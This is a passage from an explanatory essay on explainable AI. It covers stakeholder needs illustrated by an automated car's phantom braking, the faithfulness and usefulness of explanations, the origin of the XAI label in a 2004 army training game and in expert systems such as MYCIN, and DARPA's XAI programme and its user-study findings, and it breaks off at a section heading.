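# Explainable AI: how the label arose, why it covered too many aims, and what transparency and inspection still require

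## What people want when they ask an AI system to explain itself

Explainable AI (XAI) is the label for methods and research meant to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Most of these systems are built with machine learning. Engineers adjust a very large set of numbers, example after example, until the outputs are right often enough, instead of writing rules for turning an input into an output. The finished system may perform well even though nobody, including its makers, can say why it produced a particular output. Such systems are now used in lending, hiring, medicine, criminal justice and driving. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as one that shows why or how a system produced a specific output from a specific input. People who ask for an explanation want quite different things, and a single road accident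 can illustrate most of them.

An automated car brakes hard on a road that is empty ahead, for no reason anyone on board can see. The driver behind cannot stop in time, hits the car and injures her neck. Why did the car brake?

The accident is invented, but cars have braked suddenly with no vehicle ahead, and hard braking by automated cars has contributed to rear-end collisions. In June 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an inquiry covering 695,000 Teslas, after drivers had complained of "phantom braking". NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes the typical complaint as a loss of 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Those cars had driver assistance rather than full automation, and the agency identified no collisions. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) reports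 that hard braking by Zoox robotaxis contributed to four collisions, three with injuries. The road was not empty in those cases, as each involved a cyclist, a motorcyclist or some other vulnerable road user. Rear-end collisions are common among automated cars. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, examined 322 Californian crashes of cars in autonomous mode and found damage at the rear more often than anywhere else.

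### Six people ask why

The developer wants to find the fault, and how precisely she can locate it depends on how her company built the car. In a modular driving system, each part of the software passes named results, such as an object, a path or a plan, to the next. BGR's September 2026 article *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes such a system. Software uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range sensor) to identify and track objects. The system then works out whether any of them poses a risk of collision and sends a command to the brakes. The developer can replay the log and check what each part passed to the next. If the object list includes a pedestrian who wasn't there, the fault is in perception, but if the list is empty and the system still planned to stop, the fault is in a later part.

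Zoox's recall filings contain answers of this kind. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, which followed a collision in Las Vegas, attributes the defect to an "inaccurately confident prediction" of what another vehicle would do. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* attributes needless lane crossings to several causes, including mislabelled double-parked vehicles and unexpected changes of route.

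An end-to-end driving system learns one mapping from sensors to driving. Camera frames go in, steering and braking come out, and there is no object list to look up. To the developer such a car is a black box: a system whose inputs and outputs a person can see but whose workings that person cannot follow. The term is relative to the person. A modular car is a black box to its passenger too, and it may well contain parts, such as a neural network that detects objects, that are black boxes to everybody. (Aviation uses the same phrase for the flight recorder, which is close to the opposite.)

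Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, imagine a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian, and suggest that its passenger needs to hear the purpose of the manoeuvre, which was to save a life. This has some support in psychology. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) draws on Bertram Malle's account of how people explain one another's behaviour, which holds that they mostly explain intentional actions by citing goals. That sort of answer fails when a car brakes on an empty road and the passenger, who has a wheel and pedals, may have to take over. "To avoid a collision" may correctly describe what the braking software is for, but the passenger learns nothing from it about how the car will drive over the next ten miles.

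What he can use is a cue, some sign of when the braking is likely to be false. With it he could press the accelerator at those moments and leave the car alone at others. This is appropriate reliance: following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The Tesla drivers who complained had typically overridden the braking with the accelerator, which was sensible on an empty road. The same habit would be dangerous on the day a cyclist is there. (In a robotaxi without pedals the cue is worthless, and the passenger can only decide whether to ride again.)

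A crash investigator wants a time-stamped record. In *IEEE P7001*, a paper on a draft engineering standard for transparency, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) ask for details of the events before and during an accident and, ideally, of the system's internal decision process. The decision process is the harder part to provide. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, an article from the body that published the finished standard, describes driverless cars with simple event recorders whose data showed what went wrong but not why.

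A recorder of that kind would show the car's speed and when it braked. The investigator also needs to know what the software had registered at that moment and what was really on the road, which are easily confused. Martens and colleagues illustrate the difference with a loan applicant, who could ask "why did the system deny me credit" or "why am I not credit-worthy". Similarly, a complete account of the braking software would not establish whether a dog had run across the road.

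The injured driver has a claim to make and may have to defend against another, since an insurer may argue that she followed too closely. Her interest is contestation, which means challenging a decision with enough information to show that it was wrong or unlawful. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of studies with users, lists recourse and contesting among the needs of people whom a system affects. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) sorts users' needs by the questions they ask, and the driver has a "why not" question, since she wants to know why the car did not drive on. The developer's finding of where the fault lay would help her if the company handed it over. A count of how often other cars with the same software had braked with nothing in the way might also help.

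An approval authority has to decide whether cars like this one may use the road, so it needs evidence about their future behaviour, and the accident is only one sample. The Zoox case shows how different such evidence can be from knowledge of the cause. According to Zoox's chronology, the company had a stopgap in place the day after each of two collisions in April 2024. In one, the car had braked too hard for a cyclist alongside; in the other, the software had wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle approaching from behind. Talks with the regulator continued until the following March. By Zoox's account, the dispute was about risk. The company held that neither problem was a defect, because the situations were rare and the consequences mild. It still recalled the software, and NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025) lists 258 affected driving systems. When NHTSA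 closed its inquiry, it cited the recall and the available data, including Zoox's figures on hard braking after a software update.

A maker can gather such evidence into a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Somebody then has to check it. Transparency means making information available about a system's purpose, design, tests, limits and records. Inspection means that someone with the access and independence to find fault examines the system, its records and its maker's claims. Winfield and colleagues include honesty in their definition of transparency, so false or deceptive information does not count. That makes sense in a standard, where an assessor will check the information. But Zoox wrote its own recall filings, and nobody can tell just by reading a filing whether it is honest or flattering. It therefore seems better to use "transparency"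 only for disclosure and "inspection" for the checking.

The scientist, finally, wants a general mechanism, such as why a certain kind of network responds to a shadow as if it were solid, in any car that uses it. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) separates "theorists", who chiefly want to advance the state of the art, from developers, who chiefly want to deliver an application. NHTSA's Tesla inquiry illustrates the difference. Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data aligned with the company's move, in mid-2021, from radar and cameras to cameras alone. A developer could act on that at once by running the old and new software over the same stretch of road, but a scientist would have barely a starting point for explaining machine vision.

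Other authors divide the list differently. Winfield and colleagues have five groups and include bystanders, who may only want to know that the thing beside them is a machine. The six are also roles that people can move between. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports an interview study by Hoffman and colleagues in which people took up the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles that were not their own. The roles also share material. Winfield and colleagues point out that lawyers and expert witnesses depend on what accident investigators find, so Gilpin and colleagues go too far when they write that an explanation made for one role is useless to the others. Still, the fault location, the cue, the record, the grounds for a claim, the forecast and the mechanism are different things, and critics of the XAI label object that it grouped them together.

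### True of the model, useful to the person

Suppose the car is end-to-end, so the developer can see the camera frames and the braking but no labelled steps between them. She will probably turn to a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterwards. One family of methods, feature attribution, scores each input for its share in the output. Drawn over an image, the scores form a heat map, which in this case highlights the shadow of a bridge. She now has questions about both the driving model and the algorithm that drew the map, a problem Martens and colleagues observe in post-hoc methods generally. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. If the model responded to a glint at the edge of the frame instead, the map is unfaithful, even if it looks sensible.

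An interpretable model would spare her the second system, because it is simple or structured enough for a person to follow how it reaches its output without a separate explanation. One example is the rule "Brake if any object in the lane is less than two seconds away". Gilpin and colleagues favour interpretable models, other things being equal, but judge them unfeasible for self-driving cars, citing proprietary software and the need for quick responses. The need for quick responses is a weak reason, because a short rule runs faster than a neural network. The difficulty is that the car must first identify objects from millions of pixels. A modular car can therefore have a readable braking rule and still rely on a black box to identify the objects.

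An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model works. That doesn't guarantee it will help someone with their task, and an unfaithful explanation can still be helpful.

A printout of every number the network computed in the half second before the braking would be the most faithful account possible. But neither the passenger nor the injured driver could use it, and even the developer would need further tools to learn anything from it.

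How accurate an explanation needs to be depends on what someone means to do with it. Many of the Tesla complaints mentioned sunny weather and shadows on the road. A carmaker could warn drivers in the manual to expect some false braking where shadows cross the road and to be ready to use the accelerator. If the pattern in the complaints is real, drivers who read the warning would rely on the car more sensibly than before. But the shadows may not have caused the braking. Perhaps glare did, and glare and shadows tend to occur together. In that case, the passenger would be no worse off for the mistake, at least until a software update or a change of season broke the link between shadows and braking. A developer who believed the explanation, however, would spend a month on the wrong fault, and an injured driver who relied on it in court could lose the case once an expert witness tested it.

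Martens and colleagues distinguish the same two defects in their list of ways explanations go wrong. An explanation of a refused loan is unfaithful if it cites "employment stability" when the model does not use that feature, and irrelevant if it cites every available feature, most of which made no difference to this applicant's refusal.

Neither defect depends on how good the model is. Gilpin and colleagues give the example of a heat map that highlights the hospital's name on a medical scan. The map accurately shows what the faulty model relies on. If the braking car really does respond to shadows, an explanation that identifies shadows as the cause is a good one, even though it reveals a problem with the car.

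People's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor guide to whether it works. Gilpin and colleagues cite the psychologist Ellen Langer's 1978 finding that people accept empty information if it has the grammatical form of an explanation. They worry that XAI will lead people to trust systems without making those systems trustworthy. A passenger might be reassured, for example, by "The car braked because it needed to slow down." To find out whether an explanation works, a researcher has to compare it with the model or watch what people do with it, depending on whether the question is fidelity or usefulness. Understanding is a separate matter, since a passenger may understand what a heat map shows and still press the wrong pedal. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), which proposes a common framework for XAI methods, reviews the kinds of evaluation in use and adds human understanding as something to test apart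 from both usefulness and fidelity to the model.

### "Explainable" and "interpretable"

Authors disagree on what "interpretable" and "explainable" mean, and some papers swap the two meanings. Zhong identifies three positions. Some authors hold that a model with transparent workings can thereby explain its outputs, so interpretability comes first. Others hold that explainable models are interpretable by default, but that not every interpretable model yields a valid explanation. Many use the words interchangeably.

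In the draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe, explainability is the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts, so the developer's log of object lists would not count towards it. Gilpin and colleagues use "interpretability" to describe the explanation instead of the model, meaning how well a given audience can understand the system's output. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), which covers autonomous systems in places such as nuclear sites, finds no easily reusable definition of what makes such a system explainable, and no clear account of how explainability overlaps with transparency or traceability.

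From here on, "explainable AI" refers to the label and the research done under it, and does not imply success. "Interpretable" applies only to models that a person can follow unaided. An "explanation" is any account someone gives of why a system did what it did, whether or not it is faithful or useful. By these definitions, the end-to-end car with its heat map is a black box with a post-hoc explanation, and a better map would not make the car interpretable.

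## The army training game that introduced the name, 2004

The name "Explainable AI (XAI)" is first documented in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, by van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), a paper about a computer game for training US Army officers. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) credits the paper with the abbreviation, and the dictionary site Word Spy lists it as the earliest citation. An earlier use may still turn up. The army had the finished game by February 2003, so its developers could have used the name among themselves before publishing it. The adjective was older, because the computer scientist William Swartout and his colleagues had already built what they called an Explainable Expert System.

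Word Spy defines XAI as a form of machine learning, but that doesn't fit its earliest citation. Programmers had written out the tasks for the soldiers in the game in advance, and the soldiers learned nothing from data.

### Orders, log and replay

The University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies and a games company, Quicksilver Software, made Full Spectrum Command for the army. The player is a captain who commands about 120 soldiers in urban combat. Before the mission he fills in a grid that gives each platoon a task for each phase. During the fighting he sees only what a captain on the ground would see, which may be very little. He can send new orders by radio. Afterwards he and an instructor hold an after-action review to establish what happened, why, and how he could have done better.

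The captain gives orders to platoons, and the software has to go through many steps to turn those orders into the movements of individual soldiers. Van Lent and colleagues worried that players would feel their orders had no effect, or would blame the AI for failures their own orders had caused.

To carry out an order to clear a building, the software splits the task into securing the perimeter and assaulting the building. It assigns one squad to the perimeter and the rest of the platoon to the assault. It then divides the assault by floor and each floor by room, and assigns a team of four to each room. The lowest-level tasks are movement orders for individual soldiers. A faster module handles reactions that cannot wait, such as taking cover.

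The software writes a time-stamped record to a log whenever it creates or changes a task or a unit, and whenever a soldier fires. The record of a new task includes the larger task it came from, so the explanation system can later rebuild the task hierarchy as it stood at any moment. A mission lasts between 30 minutes and two hours and produces thousands or tens of thousands of records.

In the review, the player can pause and rewind a replay of the mission, with marks on a time line for casualties, first contact with the enemy and the start and end of each platoon's tasks. If he clicks on one of his soldiers, a menu offers five questions about that soldier's platoon, covering its mission, mission status, organisation, numbers and ammunition. In the paper's example, the question "What is the platoon's mission?" brings up "2nd platoon's mission is clear building", followed by a sentence listing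 the two steps, perimeter and assault. The software fills in sentence templates from the log to produce these answers. Because the menu is fixed, the player can only ask questions that the system can answer.

None of the five questions begins with "why". The answers do show how a soldier's activity follows from the captain's order, which addresses the worry about orders that seem to have no effect. But a player who asked "Why do I need to secure the perimeter before I assault the building?" would get no answer, because the task specified the sequence without giving a reason for it. Van Lent and colleagues acknowledge this and call the shallowness of the explanations their system's fundamental limitation. This limitation is serious in a training game because a captain who knows the sequence but not the reason for it will struggle to judge when he could safely depart from it.

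Early versions also explained what squads and fire teams were doing. The developers removed those explanations, partly to keep the player's attention on his platoons and partly because they exposed behaviour that did not match army doctrine. The mismatches arose because experts disagreed about how to interpret the doctrine and because development time was short. Nobody could see them just by watching the soldiers move, so the explanations were useful to developers and inspectors. Keeping such material from students is defensible, since they might learn the wrong procedure from it. But the behaviour stayed in the game, and instructors lost the best way to check it against doctrine.

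The army never tested whether the explanations helped anyone. *Exploring the Use of a Multiplayer Game to Train Infantry Company Commanders* (Beal, 2009) reports that the Army Research Institute had been evaluating training games for the infantry since January 2002 and evaluated this one in 2003. Van Lent and colleagues report that 60% of the soldiers thought the game had high training value and 18% thought it had little or none. Most found the simulation realistic enough. The results did not cover the explanations, so they do not show whether a captain who questioned his soldiers learned more than one who only watched the replay. The developers planned a separate evaluation to find out. The institute's researchers also kept building on the idea. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, by Lane, Core and colleagues, describes a later XAI tool and their work on adding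 an automated tutor to it.

### Reading the rules back

Van Lent and colleagues took the idea of explanation from medicine. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised physicians on infections. It was an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from rules supplied by human experts. Its explanations began as a debugging aid, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in a 1984 book about the project. Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the rule the program was using as LISP code. His group realised that physicians might also find the rule useful if they could read it in English. Randall Davis later renamed the command WHY and added another, HOW.

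An example from Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, involves three rules, given here in simplified wording:

- **Rule 343:** If the patient is not a compromised host (someone with weakened defences against infection), the patient is not immunosuppressed.
- **Rule 395:** If the patient is not immunosuppressed, the patient has not received corticosteroids.
- **Rule 543:** If the patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, then *E. coli* and two other kinds of bacteria are possible causes.

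MYCIN works backwards through these. To identify the organism, it tries Rule 543, which requires information about steroids. That leads it to Rule 395, then to Rule 343, and finally to asking the physician whether the patient is a compromised host. The physician can type WHY instead of answering, and the program displays Rule 343 and its goal, finding out whether the patient is immunosuppressed. A second WHY brings up Rule 395, and a third brings up Rule 543 and the search for the organism. HOW goes in the other direction, from a conclusion to the rules or answers that produced it. In Clancey's example, the physician answers "no", and MYCIN can later cite Rule 395 as the basis for concluding that the patient had not received steroids.

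The program can do this because it keeps a record that Scott, Clancey and colleagues call the history tree in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. The tree stores each goal beneath the rule that gave rise to it, and records whether each rule succeeded and, if not, what stopped it. The program can therefore also answer some "why not" questions, by showing what prevented it from using the rules that would have led to a different decision. Faithfulness is hardly a problem with these explanations, because the physician reads a translation of the rule that the program is running.

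Clancey discovered how little they covered when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. WHY could only mean "which rule needs this information, and what is that rule for?" One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but nobody had put that reason into the program. Nor could MYCIN explain why it considered meningitis before asking whether the infection was bacterial, because whoever wrote the rule had chosen the order of its conditions without recording a reason. The order in which the program tried different rules was even more arbitrary, since it depended on when someone had entered them. The captain's question about the perimeter revealed the same gap, which Clancey had described in 1983, also in a program for teaching.

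Asking the experts for the missing reasons would not always have worked, because Clancey found that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. It was also unclear how much detail to ask for, since a full explanation of the tetracycline rule soon involves the theory of chemical bonds. He concluded that an explanation satisfies people when it connects with something they already know. That is a reasonable aim for a teacher, but such an explanation can still be false. Medical students had long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by picturing the bacteria eating it. Biologists had discredited that account, but Clancey still considered it a useful mnemonic.

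*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion as the MYCIN group's overlapping reasons for wanting explanations. It also cites a survey in which 200 physicians rated good explanations the most important requirement for a computer consultant. The mixture of aims is therefore at least twenty years older than the label.

### Looking for the reasons behind the steps

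Swartout worked on a program that advised physicians on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at slightly too high a dose. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* describes informal trials in 1979 in which medical students and fellows used the program and asked questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The program could translate its own code into English, but this produced a list of steps that mixed medicine with bookkeeping. A physician would read that the program had added a condition to its "reasons of reduction" but not learn why the condition mattered.

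The missing knowledge had been in the programmer's head. Swartout compares the program to someone who can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder. He and Johanna Moore later coined the term "recap as explanation myth" for the belief that retracing a program's steps explains them. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, discusses this myth among the failings of early expert systems.

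Swartout objected to writing a reason next to each step of a program, because a programmer could change the code and forget to change the text, and the explanation would no longer match the program. His own system, XPLAIN, generated the advice program from a model of causes and effects in digitalis treatment and a set of general principles, such as giving less of a drug when something in the patient makes its harmful effects worse. It recorded how each step followed from them. When a physician asked why the program requested the patient's blood potassium level, it could reply that low potassium and digitalis both make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely, so it would reduce the dose if potassium was low.

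Van Lent and colleagues favoured the same approach for their soldiers but had not built it. If the software derived its tactics from first principles, it could retrace the derivation to answer the question about the perimeter, and the explanation would be sure to match the behaviour. But somebody would first have had to write down the principles of infantry tactics, and experts had already struggled to agree on the doctrine. XPLAIN, too, could justify a step only as far back as the principles people had given it.

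*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a system that explained a simulated fighter pilot's decisions without requiring anyone to add reasons to the pilot's program. A typical mission involved more than 6,000 rule firings, too many for anyone to want to read. Debrief restored the situation in which the pilot had made a decision, removed one fact and ran the decision again. A different decision showed that the fact had mattered.

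In Johnson's example, the pilot has started to use its weapons against another aircraft. Debrief needed only seven reruns to find what the decision depended on, including that the other aircraft was known to be hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. It could also report that the pilot might otherwise have flown closer. The user could then ask why the pilot believed the rules allowed an attack, and would learn that the other aircraft had been identified electronically and that a radar plane had confirmed the identification.

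These explanations are faithful in a strong sense, because they are based on what the same decision process does when the facts change. But they can be incomplete. Johnson notes that Debrief may miss a decision that depended on something being absent. Removing facts one at a time can also miss a factor when either of two would have been enough alone. Naval Reserve pilots who tried Debrief found it very helpful for checking the simulated pilot and building confidence in it, but Johnson gives no figures, and confidence is weak evidence that the explanations were complete.

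Full Spectrum Command used a log, as Debrief had, but left out the reruns. A captain could therefore see that a platoon was waiting but couldn't test what would have made it move.

### Why a log was enough

Clancey once titled his printout of MYCIN's rules "What Mycin Knows", but later wrote that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate. The game, too, contained representations of what people knew. A log entry for securing a building's perimeter means something to a captain because a programmer took the task and its name from the army's own vocabulary. The explanation system only had to look up what people had put there, and it could not explain what they had left out, such as the reason for securing the perimeter first.

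Debrief depended on people in the same way, even though it ran experiments. Johnson had to specify which facts about a situation the system should store, and those facts had names such as "hostile", so a pilot could understand what removing one meant. A camera image has millions of pixels that could be removed, but no single pixel means anything to a pilot or driver.

A modular driving system keeps some of this advantage because its log contains named objects and plans, but an end-to-end system keeps none. When DARPA, the US defence research agency, took up the label a decade later, it wanted explanations from systems that had learned from data. Clancey joined that programme too, in a group whose task, according to Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, was to present psychological models of explanation to the programme's AI researchers.

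## The DARPA programme that made the label a field, 2015–2021

DARPA began planning its Explainable AI programme in 2015, three years after a deep neural network's success in the ImageNet image-recognition contest set off a rush towards deep learning. Its staff spent a year surveying researchers, according to the retrospective *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning, Vorm, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *Applied AI Letters*). The agency called for proposals on 10 August 2016. The call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA, 2016), cites work on MYCIN, Debrief and the army training game as precedents. Later systems were more successful, but they learned from data and formed their own representations, so DARPA described the problem of explanation as partly a result of AI's success.

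Work began in May 2017. Eleven teams from universities and companies built systems, and a twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. DARPA had told applicants to expect budgets of about $800,000 to $2 million a year for each development team, or about $9 million to $22 million a year for all eleven.

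### What DARPA meant by "explainable"

In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), David Gunning, who created the programme, and David Aha, who led its evaluation at the time, defined an explainable AI system as one that can explain its rationale to a human user, characterise its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in the future. DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" because it wanted to make systems easier to understand through effective explanations. The name also reflected an interest in the psychology of explanation. An explanation, unlike interpretability, requires an audience, so the name suited a programme that meant to judge its systems by their effect on users.

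The definition covers more than explanation, because only the rationale explains why a system produced a particular output. A developer could supply the other two parts from test results alone.

DARPA wanted explanations for the end user, who depends on a system's output to do a job. Examples in the call include an intelligence analyst who must decide which of an algorithm's finds to pursue and a test operator who must decide how to use an autonomous system on future missions. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) describes the end user as an expert in the work but not in AI. Teams did not have to tailor explanations to different levels of expertise. An explanation had to give an understandable rationale for the machine's decision, but it did not have to persuade the user that it was correct.

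### Six questions for one user

Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), presented at a meeting for applicants the day after the call, listed six questions that users had about machine-learning systems, alongside what users of an explainable system should be able to say. In one example, an analyst is searching a large amount of video, and the system flags a clip as two trucks performing a loading activity. The last column of the table applies the questions to that clip.

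| The user's question | What the user should be able to say | What the analyst would need |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | I understand why | The features of the clip that led the model to flag it |
| Why not something else? | I understand why not | The changes that would have made the model call it, say, a breakdown |
| When do you succeed? | I know when you succeed | Results from many clips, sorted by conditions such as light and distance |
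| When do you fail? | I know when you fail | The same results, including loadings that the model missed and the analyst never saw |
| When can I trust you? | I know when to trust you | Error rates, and a view of what a false report would cost |
| How do I correct an error? | I know why you erred | A way to change the model, and a check that the change did no harm elsewhere |

Even a perfect answer to "Why did you do that?" might not tell the analyst how often the system is wrong. Error rates by time of day would help her decide when to rely on it, but they would not tell her what it had detected in this clip. In the last row, the hoped-for answer does not match the question, because someone can know why a system erred and still be unable to correct it. DARPA had modest hopes for correction, which Gunning marked as "extra credit" and the call described as beyond most machine learning at the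 time.

One of the teams, led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, later tried to answer only the questions about success and failure. *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* (Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that answered questions about pictures. The team studied its record and wrote a short guide by hand. The system was almost always right if the answer was, for example, a sport, an animal or a location, and almost always wrong if it had to read letters or numbers. It usually got "how many" questions right only when the answer was two, or sometimes one. The guide gives no reasons for these patterns. When people predicted whether the system would answer correctly, those with the guide were right 63.9% of the time, against 61.4% for those without it. The gain was statistically significant but very small, considering how blunt the advice was.

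### Three strategies and a chart without measurements

DARPA suggested three technical strategies and left applicants free to combine them or propose others.

*Deep explanation* meant altering deep networks so that they learned features people could recognise, or training a second network to produce the explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a progress update (Gunning, 2017), gives the example of a caption that identifies a downy woodpecker by its black and white colouring and the red spot on its crown. The caption may well describe the bird correctly, but that doesn't show that the classifier used the red spot. DARPA had accepted in the call that a second network might generate explanations without anyone identifying the features inside the first.

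*Interpretable models* were alternatives to deep networks, built with techniques that learn more structured or causal models from the start. One example was the Bayesian rule list, a short series of if–then rules that an algorithm learns from data.

*Model induction* left the original model unchanged. A program would experiment with it as a black box, compare inputs with outputs, and infer a simpler model that behaved approximately the same way. Unlike Debrief's reruns of the pilot's own decisions, an approximate model can be wrong about the decision it is meant to explain. DARPA also suggested using story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, though such stories need not be faithful to that reasoning.

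The agency backed all three because it believed there was a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Gunning presented this belief in a chart of predictive accuracy against explainability. Deep learning was the most accurate and least explainable technique, decision trees were the reverse, and the new techniques were supposed to improve on both. He labelled the explainability axis "notional". Nobody had measured how explainable these techniques were, and part of the programme's purpose was to work out how to measure the effectiveness of explanations. The chart therefore showed what researchers expected, though it is easy to mistake for a plot of results.

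DARPA's wording softened. The 2016 call said there "is an inherent tension" between performance and explainability, while in 2019 Gunning and Aha wrote that there "seems to be" one. The programme's retrospective reports evidence that explainability can improve performance, because training a system to produce explanations gives it extra guidance about what to learn.

Matt Turek, who took over the programme in 2019, gave an example of such a gain in his 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. A technique called Guided Zoom checks whether a classifier is relying on the right part of an image by comparing the evidence for its decision with evidence from training. It raised accuracy on a set of bird images from 82.3% to 85.0%, and on aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%. These results show that methods developed for explanation can improve a deep network, but not that a model people can follow unaided would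 do as well. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin based her attack on the supposed trade-off on that second claim.

### Measuring explanations by their effect on people

Gunning and Aha thought it would be convenient to measure explainability automatically, but held that the test of an explanation was whether it helped a user. They planned experiments with four conditions:

- **Without explanation:** people do a task with the new system, which gives them no explanations.
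- **With explanation:** the system explains every recommendation, decision or action.
- **Partial explanation:** the system gives only some of the explanation, so that researchers can see which features matter.
- **Control:** people do the task with a leading system that was not built to be explainable.

The design separates the effect of the explanations from the effect of the model. If people do better with the explanations than with the same system's answers alone, the explanations helped. Any improvement those answers alone bring over the control system comes from the model.

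The first measure was satisfaction, meaning users' ratings of how clear and useful an explanation was. The second was the user's mental model, meaning their understanding of how the system works, which researchers could test by asking what the system would do next. Researchers would also measure task performance, appropriate trust and, for extra credit, whether people could find and correct the system's errors. In the psychology team's account, a good explanation improves the user's mental model, which improves performance and allows appropriate trust.

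None of these measures directly compares an explanation with what the model computed. A person who can predict a system's next decision has probably learned something true about it, so tests of mental models would catch some unfaithful explanations that ratings of clarity would miss.

Even a correct mental model is of limited use by itself. Researchers at Rutgers University worked with GE Healthcare on a system for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in medical images. It explained each decision by showing training examples, chosen to teach the viewer as efficiently as possible. According to Turek, radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition. This is good evidence that the examples conveyed how the algorithm behaved. But a patient needs the radiologist to notice when the algorithm is wrong, and a radiologist could predict its answers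 very well without noticing its errors.

### What the studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them, for example in person or by video. The other 10,800 worked through a study on their own, many of them presumably on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave decisions. But Turek reports that explanations improved users' performance only when the task was difficult enough for them to need the help, and that the effort of interpreting an explanation could make them do worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong and particularly valuable in unusual cases. This makes sense, since a user who accepts a correct answer loses nothing by ignoring the explanation. But she has to read explanations of many correct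 answers to benefit from the few that expose a mistake.

Ferguson and colleagues found that fixed explanations, such as heat maps and lists of features, had limited benefits. They had more success using a classifier to teach people to tell similar birds apart. When a learner mistook an eared grebe for a horned grebe, the program showed which patch from a picture of one species would, if pasted into a picture of the other, push the classifier towards the first. Learners then identified 78.77% of new birds correctly from memory, compared with 74.29% for those who had seen ordinary heat maps and 71.09% for those who had seen no explanation. The test measured how well people identified birds, so it doesn't show whether they would have known when to distrust the classifier. The team later turned to explanations that users could edit to change what a system did.

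The team led by Charles River Analytics, a research company, discovered that its system's moves did not have the kind of reasons the team was looking for. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, trained a network by trial and error to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while dodging enemies. The network played well, sometimes heading towards an enemy and turning off at the last moment. The researchers wanted to be able to say that it had turned west to avoid the enemy and would otherwise have carried on. They changed one thing at a time and watched for a different move, but the network did not react consistently.

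After much debugging, Druce and colleagues began to suspect the network playing the game instead of their explanation software. They removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited and moved the player to other places. The score fell sharply each time. The network had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule for others. The researchers call its actions "fundamentally unexplainable", which seems too strong. "It memorised this situation" is an explanation, and a very useful one for a developer, though not the kind DARPA had promised the end user.

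The same team had better results with StarCraft II, a strategy game. On the team's custom map, two groups of marines defend a base, and the player can hand one group to an AI helper. Players studied the helper's decisions in an after-action review, much as the captain did in Full Spectrum Command. They could select an action on a timeline and see which factors had led to it, such as the number of enemies in one half of the map. The explanations improved the players' understanding of the helper and their joint performance with it. Without explanations, the researchers found no evidence of significant improvement. They had balanced the game so that the task was hard enough for help to matter and the helper was good in some situations and bad in others. An earlier scenario had been so complex that nobody could have learned enough about the AI in the hour or so available.

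These explanations came from a separate causal model, whose inputs were things a player could recognise. Druce and colleagues illustrate the need for such a model with a vision system that misses a pedestrian. A useful explanation might be that the system would have detected her in brighter clothing, but it receives pixels and has no input for clothing. As with Debrief, people had to supply the terms for the explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) calls for the field to move away from its present approach and criticises it for confusing correlation with causation. This criticism is less fair to researchers who deliberately changed one condition at a time, although a causal model built this way can still misdescribe the network.

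### Two plans that DARPA gave up

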